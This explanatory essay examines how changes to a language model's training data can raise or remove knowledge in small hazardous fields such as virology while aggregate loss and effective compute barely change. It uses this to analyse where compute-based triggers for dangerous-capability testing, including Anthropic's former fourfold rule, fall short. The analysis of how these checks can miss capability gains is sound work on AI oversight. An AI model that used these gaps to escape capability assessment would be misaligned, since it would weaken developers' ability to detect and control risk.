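# How training data mixtures change hazardous knowledge without changing overall loss

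## Training loss, data mixtures and effective compute

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. What it learns about a subject depends heavily on how much text about that subject it trains on, and developers choose that text. They add code, repeat scientific papers, remove documents about weapons, or have other models write new material. They track training mostly by the loss, which is the model's prediction error averaged over text of every kind. A small field such as virology contributes little to that average, so a change in the data might give a model hazardous knowledge, or remove it, while barely changing the overall loss.

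### Cross-entropy loss

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable.

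A model's error on a single token is its cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a passage reads "the virus attaches to the cell" and, after the first five words, the model gives "cell" a probability of 0.25. The loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.69 nats, and 0.01 would give 4.61. These three losses average 2.23 nats per token, and a model's reported loss is the same kind of average over millions of tokens.

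Loss per token has a drawback: it depends on the tokenizer. Take a text of 4,000 bytes (a byte is roughly one English letter) that one tokenizer cuts into 1,000 tokens and another into 1,250. If two models find the text equally predictable, with a total loss of 2,000 nats each, the first scores 2.0 nats per token and the second 1.6. The second looks better and is not. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) gives the usual remedy, which rests on the observation that a text contains the same amount of information however one cuts it up. Researchers divide the total loss by the number of bytes and convert nats to bits:

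bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss per token ÷ ln 2)

Both models in the example then score 0.72.

Bits per byte does not fully correct for differences between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. These models have learned nothing, so they should all score the same, but on English web text those with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. In a set of trained models with different tokenizers, bits per byte on a benchmark's text was only weakly related to the benchmark score. A small difference in bits per byte between models with different tokenizers therefore deserves little weight. This problem does not arise when the models use the same tokenizer.

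### Aggregate loss and domain loss

Developers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that a model cannot score well by memorizing it. The aggregate loss is the average over a broad held-out sample. *Byte Language Models* (2026) borrows one such sample from the training of the open model OLMo 3. It has 18,523 documents from sources including web crawls, books, Reddit, Wikipedia, code repositories and academic papers. The domain loss is the same measurement on held-out text from a single field, such as virology.

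Loss falls at different rates in different domains. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models on three different collections of text and measured their loss, in bits per byte, by subject on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On one collection, a hundredfold increase in computation reduced the loss on science and engineering questions from 2.45 to 1.56 and on humanities questions from 3.16 to about 1.61, nearly closing the gap between them. Larger models also improved on every regional variety of English, but the gap between American English and both Nigerian and Sri Lankan English widened. Across ten varieties, the rate of improvement tracked the number of English speakers online in each country, a rough stand-in for how much of each variety the training text contained.

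### The data mixture and the stages of training

The data mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each source or field. Developers upweight a field when they raise its share by adding or repeating text. Filtering removes selected documents or tokens before training. Synthetic data is text that a model has written or rephrased.

Most developers set the mixture several times. Pretraining comes first, uses mostly web text, and is by far the longest stage. A shorter phase called midtraining or annealing often follows, in which the developer trains the model on selected data while making progressively smaller adjustments to the weights. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes this data as more specialized, often including code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions, but still mixed with general material. Post-training, which teaches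 the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, uses far less data.

The survey by Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, gives the shares for SmolLM2, a small open model:

| Phase | Tokens | Web | Code | Mathematics | Synthetic textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining 1 | 6 trillion | 90% | 10% | – | – |
| Pretraining 2 | 2 trillion | 75% | 20% | 5% | – |
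| Pretraining 3 | 2 trillion | 74% | 16% | 10% | – |
| Annealing | 1 trillion | 58% | 24% | 14% | 4% |

Mathematics makes up about 4 percent of all 11 trillion training tokens, but 14 percent of the last trillion. The figure for the whole run would not show how heavily the developers favored mathematics at the end.

The late phase can be large or small. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports one with about a trillion tokens of code alone. The developers dropped the lower-grade web text from this phase. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering, used only about 50 billion tokens. Half were fresh web text, and half came from specific domains, with more science than usual. The researchers chose this mix partly to raise scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. They wanted a strong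 baseline for measuring the effect of filtering.

Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on next-token prediction, often with a new data mixture. Developers other than the original ones can do this. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a run of 1.27 trillion tokens: about 974 billion of mixed English and Indian-language text, 195 billion from higher-quality sources, and 100 billion of long documents. A run of that size can change what a model knows long after its original developers have stopped working on it.

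### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation on training. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one arithmetic step on a chip. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has traveled, as opposed to its speed. For a single pass through the data it is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. The basic scaling law is

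L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where:

- L(C) is the held-out loss of a model trained with compute C, when the developer splits C well between model size and data.
- E is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable.
- A is a coefficient that sets how far above the floor a model stands at a given compute.
- α is the exponent, which sets how quickly that distance shrinks.

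Researchers fit E, A and α to a series of training runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that leaving out the floor can make the fitted exponents less than half their proper value. The floor also depends on the text as much as on the model. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) puts it at 1.84 for a large collection of web text and 1.69 for a version filtered for educational value. Losses are therefore comparable only when measured on the same held-out text.

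Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponent is small, about one sixth for current models, and the loss curves of two model families agree well with that value. At one sixth, halving the gap between the loss and its floor takes 64 times the compute. With illustrative round values of E = 1.5 and A = 1,600, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a loss of 1.66 nats per token, and a model trained with four times the compute has a loss of 1.627. The geometric average probability that the model gives the right token rises from 19.0 to 19.7 percent.

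Researchers disagree about which part of this formula depends on the data. Liu and Gore hypothesize that the details of the data change the coefficient A but not the exponent, and say this needs more testing. They also describe an older view, in which the exponent comes from statistical patterns in the text and could differ between domains. If only A changes, better data has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor at every scale. With an exponent of one sixth, for example, a recipe that lowers A by 10 percent has the same effect as using about 1.9 times the compute. If the exponent changes as well, that factor grows or shrinks as models get larger.

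### Effective compute

The scaling law gives the loss for a given amount of compute. Effective compute comes from reading it the other way. It is the training compute that a reference recipe would need to reach the loss that another model has:

C_eff = (A ÷ (L − E))^(1/α)

Suppose a developer takes the recipe above as the reference and improves on it with cleaner data and a better training algorithm. The new model uses the same 10^24 FLOP but reaches a loss of 1.627. The old recipe would have needed 4 × 10^24 FLOP to reach that loss, so the new model has four times the effective compute of the old one. Gains from the recipe and gains from hardware multiply. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold "effective scaleup".

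Because the exponent is small, tiny differences in loss change the multiple a lot. If the new model's loss had been 1.630 instead of 1.627, its multiple would have been about 3.5. The multiple also depends on the fitting method. *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on a change to model architecture, estimates the multiple by drawing straight lines between the baseline's measured runs, and notes that wide gaps between runs make the estimate too high.

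A statement that a training recipe is "worth 4x" in compute is incomplete without the baseline and the scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer needed about one eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy loss target, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Most of the smaller improvements they tested gave a roughly constant multiple across scales. Multiplying the individual estimates gave a combined gain of 21.7x, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9x.

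An effective compute figure is also incomplete without the performance measure used to calculate it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the best matches. Over more than 500 training runs, this had the same benefit as using 2.1 times the compute with a strong existing filter, or 4.7 times the compute with unfiltered data. The paper measured performance by accuracy on ten benchmarks, partly because the lowest achievable loss differs between datasets. Models trained on text chosen to match those benchmarks did best on them but lost some breadth elsewhere, so the same model would have had a different multiple on other tasks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) allowed for this by defining effective compute in terms of performance on "relevant task(s)". The company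 planned to track effective compute on a weighted set of datasets such as coding and science, and called the choice of method an open research question.

Some developers have used multiples of effective compute to decide when to run dangerous capability assessments, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 policy made a fourfold increase in effective compute one of the triggers for a comprehensive round of tests. A schedule based on aggregate loss could miss a large change in hazardous knowledge if such a change can occur while effective compute stays about the same.

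### Knowledge in the weights and the ability to do harm

A model holds knowledge in its weights if it can supply that knowledge without consulting a document. Loss on virology text is only loose evidence of this, since the loss also falls when a model learns the field's vocabulary and how its papers cite one another. Multiple-choice questions are better evidence. Held and colleagues found that, with a suitable question format, loss on the exam text predicted accuracy well, including for model families not used in the fit. But as Schaeffer and Koyejo point out, the loss on a correct answer depends partly on its form and wording, whereas accuracy depends only on which option the model prefers.

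To carry out a harmful task or help someone else do so, a model needs more than recall. It has to plan over many steps, adapt a method to the available equipment and work out why an attempt failed. Someone can know the right facts and lack these skills. The reverse matters just as much for data filtering, because a model with little virology in its weights but strong general reasoning may be able to use a paper that a user pastes into the prompt or that it finds on the web. A model may also have the knowledge but refuse to answer.

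Anthropic's 2024 policy sets a capability threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also calls for tests on versions without safety training, and for testers to consider what fine-tuning, software tools and expert prompting would add. The data mixture most directly affects the knowledge stored in a model's weights. How much this changes the model's ability to help with such a task depends on what else the model can do and what its user can supply.

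## Why an average loss can miss a change in one small domain

Suppose the held-out text divides into n domains. The aggregate loss is then a weighted sum:

L = w₁·L₁ + w₂·L₂ + … + wₙ·Lₙ

Here Lᵢ is the loss in domain i and wᵢ is that domain's share of the validation tokens, so the weights add up to 1. If the loss changes in domain i and nowhere else,

ΔL = wᵢ·ΔLᵢ

If a domain supplies one in every thousand validation tokens, a change in its loss changes the average loss by a thousandth as much. Both sides of the argument about assessment schedules accept this, but they disagree about how often loss on a hazardous field changes while loss on the rest of the text stays the same.

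The weights wᵢ describe the text a developer tests on, which may differ from the training text. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, write the training shares separately as hᵢ. Changing h changes the model and therefore each loss Lᵢ, while changing w only changes how much each loss counts toward the average.

### A worked example

If a field makes up 0.1 percent of the validation text and its loss falls by 0.1 nats, the average loss falls by 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001 nats.

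To turn this into effective compute, let R be the reducible loss (the distance between the loss and its floor) and δ the fall. The scaling law gives

compute multiple = (R ÷ (R − δ))^(1/α)

With R = 1.0 nat, both for the average and for the field, the results are:

| Exponent α | Gain in effective compute, from the aggregate loss | Compute multiple on the field's own curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 8.2 |
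| 0.15 | 0.07% | 2.0 |

So the model's knowledge of the field has improved as much as it would have with a twofold or eightfold increase in compute, while its effective compute has hardly changed. The exponent greatly affects the right-hand column but has little effect on the comparison between the columns, because on a logarithmic scale the field's gain is about a thousand times the average's in both rows.

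The two published exponents measure different things. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects published values and finds that nearly all are close to 0.05 when researchers fit the whole loss without a floor. The 0.15 comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study, which counted only the loss above a floor of 1.69 nats. An exponent of 0.05 therefore applies to a total loss of perhaps 2.7 nats, not to 1.0 nat of reducible loss. Using 2.7 in the formula lowers the field's multiple from 8.2 to 2.1, almost the same as in the second row.

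The paper's own training runs show the same thing. The same data gave an exponent of 0.048 or 0.074, depending on the loss floor the researchers assumed. Both fits put the loss near 2.58 nats at 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, and lowering it by another 0.1 nats takes 2.3 times the compute under one fit and 2.5 times under the other. A twofold increase is probably the better guide at that scale. It may be too low for much larger models, since the paper's best fit has a second term that flattens the curve as compute grows. Extrapolated to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 5,000 times beyond the largest run, that fit would require about six times the compute for a 0.1-nat reduction.

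A field's curve may also differ from the average curve. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) fits a separate floor and separate exponents for each benchmark. The floor is hard to estimate for a small field, and Barkeshli and colleagues warn that working directly with reducible loss requires an extremely accurate estimate of the floor. Any single multiple for a field is therefore rough.

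One of the triggers for testing in Anthropic's 2024 policy is a fourfold increase in effective compute, and improvement in a field with a weight of 0.1 percent cannot set it off alone. With R = 1.0 and α = 0.15, the trigger requires the aggregate loss to fall by 0.19 nats. The field's own loss would have to fall by 190 nats to cause that, which is impossible because loss cannot go below zero. With α = 0.05, it would have to fall by 67 nats, which is also impossible.

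The same dilution happens within a field, because most of the words in, say, a virology paper are ordinary English. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared the loss of models with and without training on particular fields, token by token, in a few sample sentences. The models without that training had higher loss mainly on specialist terms such as "latency" and "viral", and the difference was close to zero on function words. If a fall of 0.1 nats across a field comes entirely from a tenth of its tokens, the loss on those tokens falls by 1 nat on average. A 1-nat fall on a specialist term multiplies the probability the model gives it by about 2.7, for example from 10 to 27 percent.

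### What upweighting costs the rest of the mixture

Raising a small field's share of the training data takes very little from everything else. If a developer raises virology from 0.1 to 1 percent of a 10-trillion-token run, the virology text grows from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. The other text shrinks from 9.99 to 9.90 trillion tokens, so each of the other sources loses 0.9 percent.

A version of the scaling law that separates the number of weights N from the number of training tokens D shows what this does to the loss:

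L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−a) + B·D^(−b)

*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* gives about 0.20 as a typical value for b. Suppose the last term, the part of the loss due to limited data, is 0.5 nats for the other text. Cutting D by 0.9 percent then adds about 0.0009 nats to the average loss. If the loss on virology falls by 0.1 nats, the average falls by only 0.0001 nats, leaving a net increase of 0.0008. At α = 0.15 and R = 1.0, this increase lowers effective compute by about half a percent, even though the model has learned more virology. The loss on virology would have to fall by 0.9 nats to offset the increase from the other text.

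This calculation overstates the harm to other domains because it assumes the added virology is useless outside virology. Dai and Zheng describe a more realistic arrangement, which they call "shared head, disjoint tail". Domains share their most common skills, such as grammar and basic logic, but differ in their rare, specialized ones. A model has limited capacity and learns frequent skills first. With ten times as much virology in training, each of the field's specialized skills appears ten times as often, so some that were too rare to learn now displace rare skills from other domains. The shared skills hardly change, because they already appear in every source.

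Real domains also overlap in their tails, as virology does with immunology and cell biology, which share some of its specialized material. In tests on artificial data, Dai and Zheng found that their model's predictions stayed accurate when up to 40 percent of the tail skills were shared. This supports treating the tails as separate when predicting losses, but it does not show how separate any particular hazardous field is from its neighbors.

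### The domain compute ratio

A change of 0.1 nats can be large in one field and small in another, so a raw loss difference is a poor unit for comparing fields. Roland and colleagues convert it into compute. Their baseline is a model trained on everything: general web text, code and papers, plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp at 0.25 percent of the tokens each. For each field they ask how far into its training the baseline had the loss that another model has at the end. The domain compute ratio is

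CR = sᵢ(ℓ_model) ÷ sᵢ(ℓ_baseline)

where:

- ℓ_model is the final loss, in field i, of the model under study.
- ℓ_baseline is the baseline's own final loss in that field.
- sᵢ(ℓ) is the number of training steps the baseline needed to reach a loss of ℓ.

Model size is constant, so training steps are proportional to compute. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the finished baseline's knowledge of the field, as far as loss can measure it. A ratio of 0.5 means its loss equals the baseline's halfway through training.

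To find sᵢ, the researchers measured the baseline's loss in each field about 100 times during training and fitted a curve:

Lᵢ(s) = Aᵢ·(s + s₀)^(−αᵢ)

Solving for s gives

sᵢ(ℓ) = (Aᵢ ÷ ℓ)^(1/αᵢ) − s₀

The constant s₀ adjusts the early part of the curve. The curve has no floor, so a model that does better than the baseline gets a ratio above 1. If there were a floor, a model whose loss fell below it would have no equivalent number of steps.

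With illustrative values of Aᵢ = 8, αᵢ = 0.1 and s₀ = 500, the baseline finishes with a virology loss of 2.91 nats, and a model trained on filtered data finishes with 3.10.

- Baseline: (8 ÷ 2.91)^10 − 500 ≈ 24,160 steps.
- Filtered model: (8 ÷ 3.10)^10 − 500 ≈ 12,600 steps.
- Domain compute ratio: 12,600 ÷ 24,160 ≈ 0.52.

Roland and colleagues take the baseline's figure from the fitted curve, not from its actual step count, so that an error in the fit that affects both numbers in the same way cancels out.

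The training schedule makes the ratio harder to interpret. The researchers lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) over the last tenth of each run, which usually reduces the loss quickly. A ratio of 0.5 means that a model matches the baseline halfway through its run, before its learning rate was lowered. A model that completed the full schedule with half the compute might well do better than the baseline did at that point.

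### How the ratio differs from the "compute slowdown"

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use a similar measure for models trained without medical text. They trained unfiltered baselines of different sizes, each with about the right amount of data for its size, and plotted final loss against compute. For a filtered model trained with compute C_f, they read off the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model would reach the same medical loss. The slowdown is C_b ÷ C_f, which is about 0.00014 for their largest models. The paper's headline figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is the inverse of this fraction.

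| | Domain compute ratio | Compute slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Roland and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
| Baseline | One model size, measured throughout training | A series of finished models of different sizes |
| What shrinks along the curve | Training steps | Model size and training data together |
| How to find the matching compute | Fit a curve without a floor and invert it | Draw straight lines between points on logarithmic axes |
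| Usual form | Fraction, such as 0.5 | Multiple, such as 2× |

The same gap in loss can correspond to different values on the two measures. Suppose a baseline has 1.0 nat of reducible loss in a field, half due to limited model size and half to limited data, and both terms have an exponent of 0.3. A filtered model is 1.0 nat worse. An earlier checkpoint of the baseline has seen less data but is the same size, so to match the filtered model, its data term must rise from 0.5 to 1.5 nats. The baseline was at that point 2.6 percent of the way through its run. In a series of finished models, both terms grow together as compute falls, and the model that matches the filtered one used 1.0 percent of the baseline's compute. The two measures nearly agree for small gaps. A gap of 0.19 nats corresponds to 34 percent of the run and 31 percent of the compute.

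An estimate of a very large slowdown is also only as accurate as the curve is for very small models. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so 1/7,000 of the compute used to train a model with 1.8 billion weights is enough to train one with about 22 million.

The choice of measure explains only a little of the gap between a ratio like 0.5 and a 7,000-fold slowdown. The fields differ much more than the measures do. Each hazardous field in Roland and colleagues' data makes up 0.25 percent of the tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18 percent of documents as medical. Rathi and Radford's strongest method also removed individual medical tokens from documents that were mostly about something else.

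### When the domain and the average part ways

If a developer scales up a model without changing the training recipe, average loss is a reasonable guide to the loss in each field. Held and colleagues found that the ratio between the losses in two domains follows a power law in compute. The gap in loss between humanities and science questions narrowed smoothly as compute increased, so someone who knew the recipe could have predicted one loss from the other. A new data mixture breaks that link, and can do so in three ways.

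Loss in a small domain can change substantially while the average barely changes. If a validation set had the same proportions as Roland and colleagues' training data, virology would make up 0.25% of it, so a rise of 0.3 nats in virology loss after filtering would raise the average by only 0.00075 nats. A fall of the same size would lower it by the same amount. Their filtered models kept a ratio of 0.99 on general text but fell well short of 1 on the fields they had not seen. A schedule based on aggregate loss would treat such a model and its unfiltered counterpart as equals.

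**The average loss can change when the loss on a small domain does not.** Suppose web text is 80 percent of the validation set and a better web filter lowers the loss on it by 0.02 nats. The average falls by 0.016, about as much as it would with 11 percent more compute at α = 0.15 and R = 1.0. The loss on virology text may not have changed at all. Mixture changes can lower the average much more than this when a developer optimizes for it. *Data Mixing Laws* (2024) describes a mixture chosen to minimize overall validation loss for a model with a billion weights. It performed about as well as the default mixture did with 48 percent more training steps. That kind of gain doesn't show whether the model improved in any one small field, and a developer who reads it as a sign of more hazardous knowledge may run a round of tests that finds nothing new.

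**The average loss and the loss on one domain can move in opposite directions.** The average is then misleading. This happened on a small scale in the upweighting example, and it can also happen within a single run. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) tracked the loss on the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence, and on code from GitHub. The email loss fell for about half a billion tokens and then rose, while the code loss kept falling. The emails had been the easier domain, but after about 0.95 billion tokens they were harder than the code.

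Further training on a narrow field can also improve a model in that field without improving its average loss. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) closed a loss gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on viral proteins this way, while the loss on other proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average loss over both kinds would rise if viral proteins made up less than about 4 percent of the average. This combination is the most worrying for a testing schedule, because the model would appear slightly worse overall even though it had improved on viral proteins.

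### Changing the validation text

So far the weights have stayed fixed. If a developer also changes the validation set between two models, the difference in aggregate loss has two parts:

L′ − L = Σ wᵢ·(L′ᵢ − Lᵢ) + Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)·L′ᵢ

The primes mark the later model and the later set. The first sum is real change in the model. The second comes only from the new mix of test text, and it can easily be larger because losses differ so much between domains. For a model with 9 billion weights, *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports losses of 1.54 nats per token on code and 1.68 on science and engineering text, but more than 4 on web text. Moving one percentage point of the validation set from web text to code would lower that model's average loss by about 0.025 nats without any change to the model. This drop is 250 times the effect of the field in the worked example, and at α = 0.15 and R = 1.0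 it would look like 18 percent more effective compute.

Developers can change the weight of each domain in the average loss by accident. They often set aside a random slice of the training data for validation, so changing the mixture also changes the validation set. If virology goes from 0.1 to 1 percent of both, and its loss is one nat below the average for the other text, the change in weights alone lowers the aggregate loss by 0.009 nats. If a developer instead filters out the virology documents before setting the slice aside, the field's weight becomes zero, and changes in the model's knowledge of virology cannot affect the average.

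Using one fixed set for every model removes the second sum but leaves the small weight in the first, which a developer can raise. At a weight of 10 percent, the 0.1-nat fall in the worked example would lower the average by 0.01 nats, equivalent to about 7 percent more compute. That drop is a hundred times the original one but still far smaller than a fourfold compute trigger would require, so the developer would need to measure loss in the field separately even if the average weighted it heavily.

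## The view that general scale is a good enough guide

A defender of testing schedules based on effective compute can accept that an average can hide a change in a small field, and still argue that this matters only if small fields often change on their own, which they seldom do. On this view, most improvements to a training recipe make a model better at nearly everything, including virology, and a developer can allow for the exceptions by testing early enough. Aggregate loss then only needs to track hazardous knowledge closely enough for developers to decide when to test for it.

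### The case for a single number

Full assessments are slow. For each capability threshold in its October 2024 policy, Anthropic committed to map the likely routes to harm, design and run tests for them, and forecast how the results would change by the next round. It aimed to finish within about a month. No developer can do this at every checkpoint of a training run, but loss on held-out text can be measured throughout with little compute.

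Developers can also use loss to decide when to pause a training run. Anthropic planned to do this if a model needed stronger security than the company could yet provide. It would compare any model still in pretraining with that one, and pause the run if the new model reached the same effective compute.

Testing too often can make each round less thorough. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a three-month interval, and Anthropic later concluded that this pushed its teams toward frequent evaluations rather than thorough ones. In a review of that first year on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had finished the latest round three days late. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. If developers wait for real progress before testing again,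 testers don't have to repeat a month's work on a model that has hardly changed.

Loss is predictable as well as easy to measure. Held and colleagues found that loss on every group of exam subjects fell smoothly with compute on all three of their text collections. The result depends on careful measurement. Scale explained 28 percent of the variation in loss when they scored only the letter of the chosen answer, and 61 percent when they scored the letter together with the full text of the answer. Before a run begins, a developer with a well-fitted curve can forecast roughly when the model will reach four times the effective compute of the previous one, and book testers in advance.

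Building a weapon requires planning and troubleshooting, which a model learns from text of every kind. If models usually lack those skills rather than facts about virology, it is sensible to watch a measure of general progress.

Finally, a developer can leave a margin between the models that pass its tests and the capability threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If the developer tests again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model's capability in a hazardous field can improve somewhat faster than its average capability without crossing the threshold between tests.

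### Anthropic's rule and its replacement

The October 2024 policy put this reasoning into a rule. Anthropic would first make a quick preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that description under either of two conditions:

- It was notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which the company defined as a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute.
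- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for these improvements.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic estimates that compute for frontier models grows 4.2 times a year and that better algorithms add a further factor of 2.8, which multiply to nearly 12. At that pace effective compute rises fourfold in just under seven months, so a developer moving at the average speed would reach the six-month limit first. The fourfold condition matters mainly when a developer makes a large jump, for example by training a much bigger model.

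The policy had no separate rule for a model that improves far more in one hazardous field than it does overall. The closest provision let the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, order a comprehensive assessment at any time. To use it for such a model, the officer would have needed evidence other than effective compute. The plan to weight effective compute toward data such as coding and science would have helped a little, but a small field would still have had a small weight. The six-month condition did not depend on loss, so it could have caught such a model, though perhaps months late.

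The same update removed the sixfold buffer. In its review, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not predict one with confidence, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. The company considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The 2024 policy replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further training would change the test results. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer could also limit the next increase in training to less than fourfold.

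The fourfold trigger was still in force in version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in May 2025. It disappeared when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, has no compute trigger for assessments. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis in two situations:

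- It publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analyzed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Because the policy sets no number for "significantly", a large gain in biology could count even if aggregate loss had barely moved, but only if someone at the company noticed it. The rule for internal models does not mention biological or chemical weapons, so a gain in that field alone would not trigger it before a public release.

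The end of the trigger is weak evidence against effective compute as a measure. In the introduction to the new policy, Anthropic explained its approach as a response to a collective action problem, in which a developer that paused alone might let less careful competitors set the pace. Still, the company has become more cautious about assuming that progress is smooth. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its misalignment analysis that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

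### Other developers' rules

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organization METR, collects the timing rules of several other developers as they stood in December 2025:

| Policy | When an assessment takes place |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Before any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address |
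| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | At the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
| Microsoft | During pretraining, after it and before deployment, with a repeat at least every six months |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold |

Naver, a South Korean internet company, comes closest to Anthropic's old rule. It reasons that performance usually increases with a system's size, so the amount of computing can indicate capability.

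OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their assessments on a planned release or on measured performance. OpenAI's examples of deployments that need an assessment include "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". (A distilled model is a smaller one that learns from the outputs of a larger one.) This is the clearest provision for unusual gains in any of these policies, since a small update can qualify however little compute went into it. Google DeepMind looks for new capabilities with automated benchmarks, which it may use at the end of pretraining or post-training. Both approaches can detect a gain in a single field if the developer's tests cover it.

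Some evaluation schedules still use compute. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, which can be based on time, training compute or stages of development.

### How fields improve relative to one another

The 255 models in a study by Held and colleagues support the claim that general progress carries over to particular fields. The researchers trained 85 models on each of three corpora, with compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. At each budget, they tried different splits between model size and training tokens and built the scaling curve from the best ones, so that a poor split would not distort it. The corpora differ a good deal. CommonPile consists of openly licensed text, including many academic papers and legal documents. DCLM Baseline is web text filtered for quality, and Nemotron-CC combines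 web text with synthetic rephrasings.

Held and colleagues write the power law for the ratio between two fields' losses as

G(C) = L_field(C) ÷ L_ref(C) = γ·C^Δβ

where:

- L_field and L_ref are the losses in the field of interest and in a reference field, at compute C.
- γ is a coefficient that reflects the initial gap between them.
- Δβ is the reference field's scaling exponent minus the other field's. If it is negative, the gap narrows as compute grows, and if it is positive, the gap widens.

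On Nemotron-CC, for example, the loss on humanities questions was 1.29 times the loss on science and engineering questions at 10^18 FLOP and 1.03 times at 10^20. These two ratios give a Δβ of about −0.048, so every tenfold increase in compute lowers the ratio by about a tenth.

The table shows how far other subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, were behind science and engineering at the smallest and largest budgets:

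| Corpus | Humanities | Social sciences | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29% → within 5% | 16% → within 5% | 19% → within 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → level |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → level | 8% → level |

Every gap narrowed on every corpus, as one would expect if larger models acquire general abilities that help with all subjects. This suggests that an uneven mixture matters less as models grow. The evidence is strongest for social sciences and the miscellaneous group, where the results for all three corpora ended up nearly the same.

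The humanities results are less reassuring. At the smallest budget, models trained on DCLM and on Nemotron-CC were both 21 percent behind. Both gaps had narrowed at the largest budget, but they differed by 8 points, so the choice of corpus mattered more for this comparison as compute increased. The subject groups are also very broad. "Miscellaneous" includes both health and business, so a specialized field within it could behave differently without much effect on the group's average.

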